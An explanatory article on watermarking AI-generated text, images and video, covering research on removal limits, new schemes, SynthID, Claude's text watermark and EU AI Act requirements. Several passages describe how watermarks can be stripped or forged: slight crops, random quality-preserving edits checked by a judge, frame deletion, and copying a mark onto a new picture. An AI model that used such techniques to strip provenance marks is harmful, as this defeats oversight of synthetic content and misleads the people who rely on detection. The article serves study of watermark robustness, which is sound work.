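Over 10,000 independent checks, even a pass rate of 52% is more than four standard deviations above chance. The detector found the mark after heavy compression that visibly damaged the picture, but it failed in all of more than a thousand tests after a slight crop that left the picture looking the same. Francati and colleagues conclude that image watermarks are particularly fragile, because removing a text watermark usually takes extensive edits that alter the content.

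They also prove a general limit. If each symbol of the code can take q values, no scheme of this type can reliably survive once an editor changes more than this share of the symbols:

1 − 1/q

To see why, suppose an editor replaces every symbol with one chosen at random from the q possible symbols. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so a share of 1 − 1/q changes. The result is a random string, and a detector that still flagged it would have to flag random strings in general, constantly raising false alarms. For bits, the limit is one half. Even a detector poor enough to wrongly flag half of all unmarked strings would still miss about half of the marked strings beyond the limit. Below the limit, a simple code that compares a string with the key still works, so nobody can prove a stricter limit of this kind.

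How much editing a text watermark can survive depends more on the number of plausible continuations than on the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a limit of 99.998%, but a model seldom has 50,000 plausible choices. Mazor and colleagues point out that if each token is a choice between two equally likely words, no scheme can survive targeted changes to more than half of the tokens.

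The cropping result is also less conclusive than the theorem, whose proof assumes that each symbol changes independently. A crop moves and rescales the whole picture, so the detector may be checking for the right signs at the wrong positions. A detector that tried many possible crops might find the mark again, but it would need more computing, and every extra attempt would add another chance of a false alarm.

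### The argument that any watermark can be removed

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), an earlier paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, makes a broader argument about an attacker with two tools. One makes small random changes to an output, and the other checks whether the result is still a good response to the prompt. The attacker keeps only the changes that preserve quality. After enough steps, the output is close to a random choice among all good responses. A usable detector rarely flags responses that the marked model didn't produce, so it will rarely flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key or access to the model that made the output.

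The argument assumes that the judge is reliable and that small changes can lead from any good response to almost any other within a reasonable time, without passing through bad ones. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text. After hundreds of edits, the texts still carried traces of the originals, and the best automatic judges assessed edits correctly only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% when people also had to agree that the text was still good. With the tools of the time, the attack took a lot of computation and was unreliable. These results do not refute the theorem, and better language models would make better judges.

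Francati and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, raise a different limitation of the theorem. It shows that removal eventually succeeds, but not how much of the output has to change first. Their own limit quantifies that change, but only for watermarks that they can describe as codes with independent errors.

Yossef and colleagues question whether the attacker can judge quality. Someone who finds a picture of a woman with a red umbrella doesn't know whether the prompt asked for the umbrella or the model added it. If the watermark depends on such details, removing it may require changing something the user requested. An attacker who wrote the prompt would not have this problem.

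### Marking what a picture shows

This reasoning led Yossef and colleagues to a watermark that depends on a picture's content. It needs no access to the generator's internals, only the ability to request pictures:

1. The program generates N candidate pictures for the same prompt.
2. A separate network turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and a fixed rule shortens the list to a code of a few bits. Pictures with similar content tend to get the same code.
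3. A secret function assigns each code a score between 0 and 1.
4. The program releases a picture whose code has a high score.

The selection rule corrects for candidates that share a code. If three of four candidates have the same code, the rule must select that code three times out of four, averaged over all keys. Each candidate then has the same chance of release, which makes the method distortion-free. But with one fixed key, the released pictures tend to have high scores, which is what the detector tests for.

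The method has a built-in limit on detection:

share of marked pictures detected ≤ N × false-alarm rate

Every released picture is one of N ordinary pictures, so the detector can flag it only if at least one of the N would trigger a false alarm. With 32 candidates, the detector can flag at most 32% of marked pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at most 0.32% at a rate of 0.01%. The same limit applies to any method that selects one of several unmodified outputs, including text or video.

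Yossef and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of pictures from one source, such as a social media account. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone, their detector identified 92% of single pictures with 32 candidates each, and 99.9% of groups of five. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading detected 100% of single pictures at that rate. Both also outperformed the new method after compression and colour changes.

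The content-based mark did better when a generative editor changed part of a picture. With 16 candidates, the detector still identified 70% of 80 edited pictures, compared with 60% for Tree-Ring and 37.5% for Gaussian Shading. The mark also worked on OpenAI's closed GPT Image service, where, with eight candidates per picture, a group of five marked pictures scored higher than a group of five unmarked ones about 98% of the time.

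Its main drawback is cost. Google lists Nano Banana 2 Lite at $0.034 per picture, so 32 candidates cost about $1.09. Thirty-two ten-second videos at $1 each would cost $32.

### Text from denoising, images from tokens

Most text watermarks are designed for chatbots that write from left to right, and most noise watermarks are designed for diffusion models that generate images. Researchers have also adapted watermarks to two less common types of model, diffusion language models and token-based image generators.

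A diffusion language model such as LLaDA starts every reply from the same masks, so it has no random starting noise to hide a signal in. The green list is also harder to apply, because whether a token is green depends on the previous token, which may still be masked when the model fills in the current position.

Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by averaging over the words that might fill the masked position. Suppose the previous word will be "cold" with probability 0.7 and "wet" with probability 0.3, and "grey" is green only after "cold". The program then gives "grey" about 70% of the usual boost. It also favours words that are likely to make their neighbours green. The detector used for ordinary chatbots works unchanged. It detected more than 99% of marked texts, and the watermark was similarly resistant to editing. A pseudorandom code assigns its bits to fixed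 positions, so in principle it should also work when words are generated in any order.

A program can favour green tokens while a token-based model like Janus-Pro generates an image, just as it does for text. But the finished picture consists of pixels, and when the detector converts them back into tokens, many differ from the ones the model generated. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found in 2025 that this alone could erase the watermark. They retrained the network that converts between tokens and pixels to make it more consistent, and added a second signal that helps the detector undo rotations and crops.

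These results suggest that how a model generates output determines where a watermark can be inserted, while the type of output determines how well a detector can read it. LLaDA needed a new insertion method but not a new detector, because its output is still text. The text insertion method can be used with Janus-Pro, but detecting the watermark is difficult, as it is with Stable Diffusion. Each conclusion depends on a few studies, and no one has compared all four combinations of generation method and output type under the same edits.

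### Signals across video frames

A watermark detector can combine evidence from all the frames of a video. If each frame of a ten-second clip has a z-score of only 0.5, no single frame comes close to proving that the clip is watermarked. But if the frames are independent, the combined z-score for all 240 is 0.5 × √240, or about 7.7.

This works only if the detector knows which part of the signal belongs to which frame. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *SKeDA* that earlier noise watermarks encrypt each frame with its own key sequence. If someone deletes frame 61, the detector reads frame 62 with the sequence for frame 61, and every later frame with the wrong sequence too. Only the first 60 frames still contribute, and z falls from 7.7 to 1.9. Reordering frames or changing the frame rate causes similar mismatches.

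Yang and colleagues use one base sequence for the whole video and shuffle it differently for each frame. The detector can then combine the evidence from the frames without relying on their original positions. The noise still follows its usual bell curve, so the watermark shouldn't affect quality.

Compression is the second difficulty. Common video formats such as H.264 store some frames in full and describe the others mainly by how they differ from their neighbours. They also discard details that viewers are unlikely to notice, so the damage to a watermark varies from frame to frame. The *SKeDA* detector compares neighbouring frames and gives more weight to the stable parts. Yang and colleagues report that their method is 5% to 20% more robust than leading alternatives under H.264 and the newer H.265. This relative improvement doesn't measure what share of compressed videos a detector would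 catch at a given false-alarm rate.

Their generator adds motion to Stable Diffusion, which handles each frame as a separate picture. Newer systems such as Veo 3 compress space and time together, so a single value in the noise can affect several frames. Deleting one frame might damage the signal differently in these systems.

Developers can also add a mark to the finished frames. This works with any generator, but Yang and colleagues argue that it can leave visible flaws and that strong compression or deleting frames can destroy the mark.

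### What companies use now

Google introduced its watermark, SynthID, for images in 2023 and extended it to text and video in 2024. SynthID uses a different method for text than for images and video. For images and video, one trained network makes tiny changes to the pixels of the finished image or of every video frame, and another network detects them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Because the method doesn't depend on how a picture was made, other companies can use it too. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its images.

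SynthID-Text chooses each token by drawing several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and running a knockout tournament between them, with secret scores that depend on the key and the preceding words. Suppose a tournament has a single round between two candidates, each with a score of 0 or 1. If two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, and the winner's average score is 0.625, against 0.5 in unmarked text. If one word has a probability of 0.99, the candidates are nearly always the same, and the average is 0.505. Reaching a z-score of 4 takes about 256 tokens in the first case and 163,000 in the second. Real tournaments have more rounds and need less text, but predictable passages still carry far less of the signal.

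Anthropic adopted a version of this method for Claude in 2026. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the key and a few preceding words determine choices, such as between "overcast" and "grey", that would otherwise depend on a random number. The watermark is weaker in factual passages and code, where often only one token is right. It is also weak in text that Claude has only proofread, because a person chose nearly all the words. A translation carries the full watermark, since Claude chooses every word.

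Anthropic reports finding no effect of watermarking on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. It also cites Google's test on part of Gemini's traffic, in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked replies. Such ratings could miss subtle effects, but the distortion-free design is a separate reason to expect little harm.

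By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and for several older ones. In six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

A detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Anthropic states that the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, so it can't reveal who made the request. It also doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged, since someone could reverse a marked sentence's claim by adding the word "not", and the mark would survive. Making a mark better at surviving honest edits also makes it more likely to survive deceptive ones. Images have similar problems, because attackers can sometimes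 make a new picture that carries the mark of an old one.

People who run an open model themselves can skip the step that adds the watermark. Stable Signature instead trains the watermark into the network that expands Stable Diffusion's compressed picture, though further training can weaken the watermark.

### What the EU requires for each type of output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*,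 2026).

The Act doesn't prescribe a particular technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies can do to comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The table gives the code's usual requirements.

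| Output | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Very short plain text | No | No |

Signed metadata is a note attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals any tampering. It is easy to check, but a screenshot or a change of format can remove it. The watermark stays in the content, so the two methods cover each other's weaknesses. Plain text loses any metadata when someone copies and pastes it, leaving only the watermark.

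Text therefore gets the weakest protection under the code, and a 200-token threshold is low for a statistical test. If 55% of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, z is 1.4, and about 9% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts, and to compensate, they let companies restrict text detectors to verified experts. This also makes it harder to keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it.

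Anthropic's approach to image files differs from the one in the table. Claude attaches signed metadata to formats such as PNG and JPEG, which Anthropic says is not embedded in the picture. Anthropic mentions no watermark for these files in its announcement. The code allows a single technique if a company can prove that it works as well as two. The Act requires only that the marking be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

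Companies can add other records, and the suitable kind depends on the type of output. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code considers fingerprinting more suitable for audio and visual content. Fingerprinting stores a compact description of each output for later comparison. Logging, which keeps a record of what the model produced, suits text better, but neither method is enough on its own.

The law also exempts systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially change what the user supplied. This fits the technical limits, since a text in which Claude has only corrected three commas can hardly carry a watermark. Common European standards for marking content and making detectors work together are still unfinished, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day the transition period ended. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the code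 lets companies rely on their own documented tests, which regulators can review.
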